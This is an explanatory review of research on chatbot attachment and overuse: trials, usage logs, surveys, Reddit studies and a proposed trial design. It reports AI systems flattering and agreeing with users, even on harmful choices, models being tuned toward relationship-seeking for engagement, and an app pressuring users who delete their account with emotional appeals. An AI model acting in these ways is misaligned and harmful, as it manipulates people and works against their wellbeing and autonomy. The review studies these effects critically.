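Engagement and attachment both peaked at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version, at a strength of 1, less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment. A company tuning for engagement would have a reason to stop adding warmth before the model became cloying, but only at about the point where attachment is greatest.

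Attachment changed differently from enjoyment. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, a measure the researchers call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Participants' sense that the model understood them declined, also faster with the warmer versions.

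The rise in distress is weaker evidence of growing attachment than it looks, because it came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good. They could have been sad about losing it without having become more attached each week. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more convincing, since everyone was about to lose the model.

The researchers also examined how each person's feelings changed, using the distinction between wanting and liking from the rat experiments. They measured liking by the ratings after each conversation and wanting by the sadness on Fridays.

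| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Wanting rose while liking fell | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose while wanting fell | 13.8% |

The 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less fit the pattern researchers associate with dependence. However, this grouping uses only the direction of each change, so a small change counts as much as a large one. Wanting rose for 68% of all participants, probably partly because the trial was nearing its end.

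Warmth also explains little of the 23%, since most of these people would probably have shown the pattern with a cold model too. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

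At the end of the month-long trial, participants learned that the researchers would shut the model down. They could leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to it, and 44% said goodbye. In a separate study, people had just one conversation with the model, and the odds that they said goodbye were about half as high. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who stay in a month-long trial may already be more interested in chatbots. Within the month-long trial, where assignment was random, people said goodbye to warm and cold versions at similar rates overall.

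### Whether a month of conversations did any harm

The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than the cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. This rules out an effect as large as the 0.09 standard deviations that people gained by giving up Facebook for four weeks. Loneliness and social connection didn't clearly change either.

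These results compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would have been better off without any. The only evidence on that is a non-randomised comparison with people who had a single conversation. People who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as that group, while those who discussed policy for a month were slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. The trial therefore gives no sign that a month of short conversations made people worse off, although personal conversations may have taken time they could have spent on something better.

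The trial's main limit for judging whether overuse settles is that the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend. Someone who was bored by the third week still had a reason to turn up, and someone who wanted an hour a day could not have it. The trial can therefore show that people become attached to a model, but not how much they would use it if they chose freely.

### Other evidence on attachment

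Emotional use of ordinary assistants can also produce attachment. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment to the chatbot rose by 33 percentage points in the first group, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, note that this group's dependence on it did not significantly increase. A quarter of the people who started the five-week study dropped out, and they may have felt the least attached.

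In an older trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. The participants found it less appealing over time and did not come to see it as a friend. Mitsuku was much simpler than current chatbots, so its novelty may have worn off sooner.

Memory seems to have a limited effect on how people respond to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice every day for five days. The model had access to earlier conversations with some participants, the results of a survey about others, and no information about the rest. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it changed mainly because they talked to it repeatedly, not because it was personalised. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that memory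 made the model seem more like a friend but no more engaging. Neither trial covered years of shared history, which might make a chatbot harder to give up.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person got a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Emotional dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

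The participants who were most dependent after the first week tended to be less dependent by the end. A one-point gap between two people's initial scores shrank to about 0.76 points after four weeks. This could mean that dependence corrects itself, but measurement error alone could produce the same pattern, as with the gambling questionnaires.

Users of the expressive voice were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But overall, voice users chatted for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text users. Because the comparison holds time constant, it leaves out any dependence the voice caused by making people chat longer.

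### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Heavy use of a companion chatbot could be justified if it made people less lonely. Single conversations seem to reduce loneliness for a while, as in the GPT-3 experiment that Tappin describes, but trials lasting weeks have mostly found no such benefit.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but this difference disappeared by the end.

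Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships. But they scored no better or worse on the social health questionnaire, so they may have been mistaken about how much it helped.

In another trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks doing one of three daily tasks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot, or writing a single sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot worked no better than the journal, even though the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend. First-semester students have unusually much to gain from meeting one another,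 so a stranger's advantage over a chatbot may be smaller for people who already know those around them.

The OpenAI and MIT participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Because everyone in that trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused either change. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign people different amounts of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore chatted more.

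Some of the more positive results come from studies of older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain. They talked to a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly among those who followed an enhanced routine. The comparison group also used the assistant, so the study can't show how participants would have fared without it.

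*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) combines three randomised trials, some of which may have used robots, with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a large effect if accurate. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.

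*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026) rates the evidence that therapy chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term as stronger than the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. People may also no longer need a therapy chatbot once it has worked, whereas a companion that relieves loneliness only during the conversation gives its users a reason to keep returning.

### Whether people find their friends less satisfying

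In the earlier example of a chatbot and a circle of friends, heavy use did lasting harm because it made time with friends less rewarding. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested something close to this. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o or did not talk to a chatbot for the study. One version agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them.

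People who used the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for people who used the neutral version. This seems to explain part of the drop in satisfaction. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

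However, they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their emotional well-being was no different. The trial therefore supports the first step in the example, that a chatbot makes friends seem less rewarding, but not the second, that people then withdraw from those friends. Three weeks may be too short for the second step to appear. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

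In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, people with the agreeable version felt more understood as time went on, so there is little sign that a first impression exaggerates how much people would like it after a month, as it may for the warm versions of Llama. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend with those warm versions, and it isn't clear why.

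### Giving up AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to the social media deactivation experiments. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half were paid to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for only one day, at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 sites, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

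During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. People in that group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. An assistant that nobody thinks of as a companion may therefore replace some contact with other people. Each question someone takes to a chatbot replaces very little contact, so they could easily overlook how much they lose in total.

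The longer break did not change people's emotional state or general well-being. It also had no clear effect on their working hours, but the researchers did not measure how much work people got done. The trial therefore found one benefit of lower use without comparing it with what people lost.

People who used AI for more minutes a day did not gain more from the break, although those who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did. As with Facebook and Instagram, this counts against the idea that long hours in themselves cause the harm.

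Two weeks after the break ended, the group that had given up AI for longer reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time spent, messages sent or sessions started.

If the records are right, people went back to roughly their old level of use within two weeks, as they would if that level were stable. However, there may still have been a modest lasting reduction. Members of the longer-break group who shared their records used ChatGPT for 68 minutes less in those two weeks than in the two weeks before the trial, or about 5 minutes less a day, but this figure is very imprecise. The records also cover only ChatGPT, so they wouldn't show a change in the use of other assistants.

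Self-reports cover AI use more broadly but are easier to distort. Someone who has just been paid $80 to give up AI for two weeks may feel they ought to have learned something from it. Because the researchers measured use only once after the break, they can't tell whether any remaining gap was shrinking, as the gap did in the social media payment experiment.

At the follow-up, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the longer-break group than in the one-day group. If people in the longer-break group had gone back to their old level of use, that level alone can't have made them lonely. They may have kept asking other people for help, or they may really have been using AI less, as they said. Uneven dropout could also have affected the result, since 86% of the longer-break group finished the main part of the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

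The trial also does not show that people's normal use was overuse. The researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and they did not offer anyone a way to limit their own use. Someone might knowingly keep an assistant that makes them lonelier if it saves them five hours a week.

### What people do when they are free to stop

In most of these trials, people could not freely choose how much to use a chatbot while the researchers were measuring its effects.

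| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Whether use was free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder or warmer versions of the model | No, one session each weekday |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | No, 12 sessions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Chatbot without personalisation | No, one session a day |
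| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | Partly, at least 5 minutes a day |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks of follow-up | One day without AI | Only after the break |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | No, a daily task |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks, then 4 weeks of follow-up | Word games | Only after the trial |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 | 5 weeks | AI use as usual | Partly, at least 10 minutes a day |

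In the OpenAI and MIT trial, researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes, with text users slightly lower, and use changed little over the four weeks. Most people seem to have done roughly what they agreed to do, so the steady average is weak evidence that use settles at a stable level on its own.

A few people went well beyond the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day. Their use is better evidence of what people wanted than use near the minimum, but the trial's average can't show whether it was rising, falling or steady. The product's design also affected how long people stayed, since those with the expressive voice spent about 40% more time than those who typed. Part of that difference may be because a spoken reply takes longer to hear than a written one takes to read.

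The Replika trial gives a better view of voluntary use, because Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants again four weeks after the daily task ended. In each group, 65 people replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app at all, compared with 40 (62%) in the word-game group who had kept playing. At the follow-up, six were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games.

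For most of these people, three weeks of daily use did not create a lasting habit. If chatbot habits fade as fast as Allcott and colleagues estimate for social media, only about a fifth of the habit built up during the trial would remain after four weeks. Whether people still used Replika by then would depend mainly on how much they liked it, and most seem to have preferred Wordle.

However, these participants had not sought out a companion chatbot, and people who install Replika because they are lonely may be much more likely to keep using it. The six who continued are the most relevant to whether overuse settles at a stable harmful level. In the follow-up, they reported how long they had carried on, but were not asked how many hours they spent using it or whether they wished they spent fewer.

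The follow-up is also a reason to be cautious about what people say they will do. In the steering trial, people who had talked to a warm version rated themselves 6 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues did not check whether they later did.

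## Usage records, repeated surveys and case reports

In most chatbot trials, researchers told people how much to use the product. Company records show how much people use it when nobody tells them, sometimes over years. But they rarely show whether people wanted to use it that much or how that use affected the rest of their lives. Surveys and personal accounts address those questions, though less reliably.

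### ChatGPT use by sign-up date

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) grouped ChatGPT's users by when they signed up. In every group, the number of daily messages per weekly active user (someone who had used ChatGPT that week) rose over time. The researchers attribute the rise to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses.

The average count per active user can rise simply because light users leave, even if everyone who stays cuts down. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half send 2 messages a day and half send 20, for an average of 11. A year later, 45 of the light users and 5 of the heavy users have left, and everyone who remains sends 10% fewer messages. The average among active users is now 16.4, about 50% higher, although the group's total has fallen from 1,100 messages a day to 819.

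A group's total doesn't have this problem, because people who leave count as zero. Chatterji and colleagues also report that total messages from the earliest group of users declined somewhat during 2023, started growing again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 were higher than ever. Departures can't produce a rise, so either the people who stayed added more use than the leavers took away, or some leavers came back. The group's total use had therefore not settled at one level in its first two and a half years, during which the product also changed a great deal. A small number of very heavy users could account for most of the growth, and the total can't show how many people were responsible.

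Newer figures, which OpenAI published in June 2026, show that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The figures come from one in every thousand accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months, so the 50% figure covers only users from about the first six weeks of sign-ups.

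OpenAI compares message counts with those from the first 28 days, but does not say whether someone who quits in the third month counts as zero in the sixth or is left out of the calculation. If everyone in a group started at 10 messages a day, then half rose to 15 and the other half quit, average use would be up 50% among those who stayed but down 25% across the whole group.

OpenAI also reports that users doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. The count includes every task a person has ever used ChatGPT for, so it can't fall. Someone who tried four tasks in the first month and four more over the next five months has doubled their count, even if they now use ChatGPT for only one.

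Neither set of figures shows overuse, and most of the messages don't look like companionship. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role play. However, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, mainly because existing users changed how they used the product.

### Whether individuals change their habits

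A trend across a whole service can come from new users who behave differently. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated this effect from changes in individual users' behaviour by following 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Across the service, the sentences people wrote to the chatbot became about 1.5 times as long, but individual users' sentences grew by only 6–10%. Most of the trend came from people who joined later and wrote longer sentences from the start.

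The people who went on to use Copilot on the most days wrote more complex messages and took on more professional tasks than other users from their first conversations. This counts against the idea that heavy users start out like everyone else and become heavy users through use itself, although habit could still affect how often they come back.

Hicke and Tomlinson call users' habits "sticky", but their result is about what people do when they use Copilot, not how often they use it. They divided each person's record into quarters by active days rather than calendar time, so someone who went from daily to monthly use would look unchanged if their conversations stayed the same. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge.

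For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues obtained longer records by paying 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. They then used GPT-4o to label each exchange by whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. The share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

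That measure rises automatically when people chat more. If one exchange in 50 is companionable, someone with 25 exchanges a month has a 40% chance of at least one, and someone with 60 has a 70% chance. The companionable share of each participant's exchanges is a better measure, and it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. Emotional use therefore grew among these people but remained a small part of their overall use. Karnam and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels for these roles against human judgements and found them 72% accurate, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

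Participants also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This excluded anyone who stopped using ChatGPT in the first month, so the histories can show how long-term users change but not how many people keep using it.

ChatGPT's behaviour changed more than its users' did. From mid-2024, the share of its messages with human-like language, such as saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to 60%. The share of users' messages that treated it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%.

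The histories also show that, in conversations with more than one exchange, ChatGPT ended about 43% of its replies with a question or suggestion, which one person in the earlier interview study had compared to social media. Users took up the suggestion a little under half of the time. After the release of GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Suggestions may have made conversations longer, but the records can't establish this because longer conversations also contain more chances to follow one.

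### The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Overuse concentrated in a few people would barely show in averages across all users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which accompanied the OpenAI and MIT trial. Each day, the researchers added to the group the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages. They used a language model to search conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection or requests for support, without anyone reading them.

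Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never showed any given sign. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. A survey of 4,076 voice users found only small differences between heavy users and a random sample. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

The researchers followed the heavy users for up to three months. For most people, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed flat or fell, but for a minority it rose. This is weak evidence that emotional use usually settles or fades, because people entered the group on one of their days of heaviest use. Someone who is home with flu and talks to ChatGPT all Tuesday will probably talk to it less the following week, whatever their long-term habits are. If days of unusually heavy use are also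 unusually emotional, the share of conversations with emotional signs will tend to fall afterwards too.

The analysis also left out people with fewer than 14 days of use, roughly half of the group. A steady share of emotional conversations doesn't mean steady use. Someone who went from one hour a day to four would look unchanged if half their conversations were affectionate throughout. The study identifies the people most worth following, but doesn't show whether their hours of use level off.

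Phang and colleagues could not tell why emotional signs increased in the minority. The chatbot may have drawn these users in, or something may have happened in their lives, such as a bereavement.

### Addictive screen use in adolescence

Repeated surveys can measure loss of control, which usage records don't capture. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used data from a study that followed 4,285 American children from about age 10. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about compulsive use, difficulty stopping and distress when they could not use a product. The researchers then used a statistical model to group children whose scores had followed similar paths.

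Psychiatric News' *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025) gives the share of children on each path. The shares for the low paths below are what remains after subtracting the shares for the other paths.

| Product | High score | Increasing score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Nearly 50% | 25% | About 25% |
| Social media | 10% | 31% | About 59% |
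| Video games | Over 40% | No such group | Under 60% |

The video game scores were stable, with a large group of adolescents reporting about the same high level of symptoms for two years. For social media, rising scores were three times as common as high ones. But these scores measure symptoms, not hours of use, and each path is an average for a group, so individual children could have moved up and down around it. With only three surveys, the study also can't show whether the rising scores later levelled off.

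By about age 14, 5.1% of participants had shown suicidal behaviour, such as an attempt or preparation for one, and 17.9% had had suicidal thoughts, according to The Star's *Real risk to youth mental health is ‘addictive use’, not screen time* (2025). Xiao and colleagues found that children on the increasing social media path had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those on the low path, and children on the high path had 2.39 times the risk. Together with the shares in the table, these ratios imply rates of roughly 3% on the low path, 7% on the increasing path and 8% on the high path. These differences are serious, although more than nine in ten children on each path showed no suicidal behaviour.

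Total screen time at the start of the study was not linked to these outcomes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson takes this to mean that time on screens does not predict mental health. But the researchers used screen time from about age 10 and addictive use from about 12 to 14, and measured the outcomes at 14. A recent measure will usually predict better than one from four years earlier, so although the study gives good reason to ask about more than hours, it is weak evidence that hours don't matter.

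It also can't show that addictive use caused the harm. Amy Orben, who studies technology and mental health at the University of Cambridge, points out in the same reactions that poor self-control could lead to both. Another psychologist, Lisa Henderson, notes that distressed children may turn to games, which could then make their distress worse. The last survey of addictive use took place in the same year as the mental health assessment, so for some children the distress may have come first.

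### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Few studies of people who use chatbots for company have lasted as long as a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. In each survey, 26–30% had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the average frequency of this use did not change significantly.

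The average may have stayed flat because equal numbers of people started and stopped. This is harder to check because only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys.

Folk and Dunn also examined whether isolation came before chatbot use or after it. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because they had not planned these analyses in advance.

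Even if isolation increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases isolation, use need not keep growing. Suppose that each extra point of isolation leads to 0.3 extra points of use, and each extra point of use leads to 0.5 extra points of isolation. One extra point of isolation then adds 0.15 points after one round and about 0.02 after the second. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how long isolation lasts by itself.) The feedback would make people somewhat lonelier than they would otherwise have been, and then die out. Whether use settles therefore depends on the strength of the two effects, not just their direction.

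Hedrih reports that people who went through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. This also fits poorly with the idea that loneliness drives people to chatbots.

A Stanford study collected more detail on companion users but measured them only once. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. The link was strongest among those who mainly wanted companionship. Intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had high well-being.

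Stanford HAI warns of a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to AI companions and then see other people even less. This is possible, but a single survey can't show it, because people with low well-being may use companions more in the first place.

The study shows why it is hard to identify companion users. Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but more than half described a chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. The survey let people choose only one main use, so someone who wanted both fun and company could report only one.

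Researchers in Finland analysed how the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users changed over time, and also interviewed some users. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that signs of distress in the users' language increased. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, argues that an endlessly supportive companion makes human relationships seem more demanding, so people eventually stop reaching out. This is similar to the earlier example of a chatbot and a circle of friends. But people may also start using Replika just as their lives are getting worse, and their posts would then show more distress whether or not the app contributed.

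### When a company changes the chatbot

A product update disrupts many people's habits at once, so researchers can study the effects without recruiting or paying anyone. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on chatbots' goodbyes, analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts in the Replika forum rose from 13% in the 30 days before the update to 38% in the 30 days after. In the ChatGPT forum, it rose from 20% to 33% over the same interval around the GPT-5 release.

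Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". People who were upset had more reason to post than people who hadn't noticed a change, so these percentages don't describe users in general.

The posts are strong evidence that some people were attached, but attachment is not the same as overuse or harm. People also grieve for good friends, and De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can make someone more resilient. The posts also do not show how much people used the products afterwards. To test whether use is stable, a researcher would need records of the same people's use before and after an update, preferably one the company later reversed, to see whether use returned to its old level.

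Users can also move to another product. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants initially saw it differently from their own companion, but their perceptions of the two began to converge from the third week. Because the researchers scheduled the sessions, this doesn't show that people would have chosen to switch, but it is a reason not to treat a fall in one app's use as evidence that a habit has ended.

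### People who call themselves addicted

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. They found three main patterns: losing oneself in role play, becoming attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and asking endless questions. The "genie" in the title refers to chatbots giving people almost anything they ask for, immediately and with hardly any effort. Users described being unable to stop thinking about the chatbot, feeling anxious when they tried to quit, and neglecting work, studies or relationships.

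UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes one person who wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Someone whose overuse has settled at a stable harmful level might write this, because they have tried to stop and their use has returned. Someone who alternates between a week of heavy use and a week of none might also write it. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how much the person used the app each time they came back.

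Some products make leaving harder. According to UBC News, Character.AI warns people who are deleting their account that they will lose "the love we shared" and their memories together. People who delete their account as a commitment device see this message just as they try to carry out their plan.

Some users cut down by writing, drawing, gaming or taking up other hobbies. For those emotionally attached to a chatbot, building relationships with people helped most. This fits Heyman's view that heavy use depends on the alternatives, though the evidence comes from users' own explanations of what worked. Some may have found it easier to make friends because they had already begun to lose interest in the chatbot.

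Shen and colleagues selected posts by people who thought they had a problem, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. People who lost interest in a chatbot after two weeks had little reason to write about it. The posts are still strong evidence that some people experience chatbot use as a loss of control.

### What a verdict can establish

Lawsuits can reveal one person's history in more detail than any survey. Lawyers can demand a company's internal documents and question its staff under oath, which is how a Tennessee jury heard about Instagram's aim of increasing teenagers' sessions. The central issue in cases over addictive design, such as K.G.M. v. Meta, which a jury decided in March 2026, is whether a company's product design harmed a particular person.

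Jurors in a civil case of this kind generally have to conclude that the product's design more likely than not helped cause the harm before they can find for the plaintiff. They don't have to decide whether the person's use had settled, was still rising or came and went. A verdict also doesn't show how many other users the product harms, because lawyers choose plaintiffs with strong cases. A verdict for the company wouldn't show that the product was safe, because jurors might believe that a teenager overused an app and still conclude that problems at home caused the harm.

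The documents and testimony from a lawsuit may be more useful for research on overuse than the verdict. An internal experiment comparing two designs in thousands of users would still be informative if the plaintiff lost.

### The dispute over addiction questionnaires

Researchers have developed at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* objects to calling intensive or habitual chatbot use an addiction. It argues that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, and that researchers should use the word only if there is convincing evidence of, among other things, negative consequences and impaired control.

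Criteria designed for drugs can also describe harmless use of a tool. Three common criteria are tolerance, withdrawal and salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour). A programmer might work with a chatbot all day, use it more each month as it takes on harder tasks, and get irritable when it breaks down before a deadline. This person could score highly on questions about all three criteria without using the chatbot more than they would choose in advance.

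Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher on the study of Reddit posts, takes the opposite view. He told UBC News that AI addiction is a growing problem and that some researchers deny it is real. His team looked for six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with the rest of a person's life and relapse after trying to stop, neither of which the programmer would have. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that users did describe failed attempts to quit.

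The two sides are partly arguing about different people. The posts are evidence that some users, by their own account, have lost control and suffered for it. They don't show that researchers can use a questionnaire to tell such users apart from the much larger number who use chatbots heavily and are fine. To show that, researchers would have to give the questionnaire to ordinary users and check whether high scorers later do worse. The study of American adolescents did something like this for phones, games and social media, and higher scores were linked to worse mental health. This is some evidence that questions about compulsive use measure a real problem, but it does not validate chatbot questionnaires for adults.

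A total score also doesn't show which questions produced it. Failed attempts to cut down are fairly direct evidence of overuse, whereas tolerance may only reflect habit, which can be harmless. Two people could get the same score, one because they keep reinstalling an app they want to quit and the other because they have found more uses for it.

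## How to measure whether overuse has settled

Researchers could run one randomised trial to find out whether overuse of a companion app has settled at a stable harmful level. The trial could test whether use returns to its previous level after a disturbance, whether people would choose in advance to use the app less, and whether using it less would do them good. It would need thousands of people and most of a year.

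### Setting up the trial

The trial should recruit established users, say those with at least six months on the app, separately from new users. New users' use is probably still rising or falling, so an average over both groups would not describe either group accurately. The adverts shouldn't mention overuse, because people who already want to cut down would be the most eager to sign up.

A phone log misses use on a laptop, so it can understate or overstate a change in total use. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less on their phones, they said they also used it 8 minutes a day less on other devices. People with time limits on their phones said they used it 4 minutes a day more elsewhere. A company's account records cover every device but miss rival apps, so researchers need both kinds of log. Self-reports can't replace them. After the break from AI assistants that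 Zhao and colleagues studied, people reported a large drop in use that their ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm.

For the first 12 weeks, the researchers should only observe how much people use the app, because if use is already drifting, there is no steady level to return to. They should then toss a coin for each person to decide who gets paid to use the app less for three weeks, and toss again to decide who gets a tool for setting their own time limits. The payments test whether use returns to its earlier level after they end, and the limits help measure overuse. People in the comparison group should receive about the same amount of money with no conditions, since extra money might improve someone's mood however they use the app.

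Paying people to stop completely would change their use more, but only those willing to stop would join, and some would break the rules. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of the people who were assigned two weeks without AI and finished the trial fully complied. Researchers should compare everyone by assigned group, even those who broke the rules, because the people who find it easiest to comply are probably the least attached to AI.

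A single intervention of one size can't show whether a person has two stable levels of use. To look for a second level, the researchers could randomly vary how long the payments last, from one week to several months. If people return to their earlier level of use after a short period of payments but stay at a lower level after a long one, they may have crossed a threshold between two stable levels.

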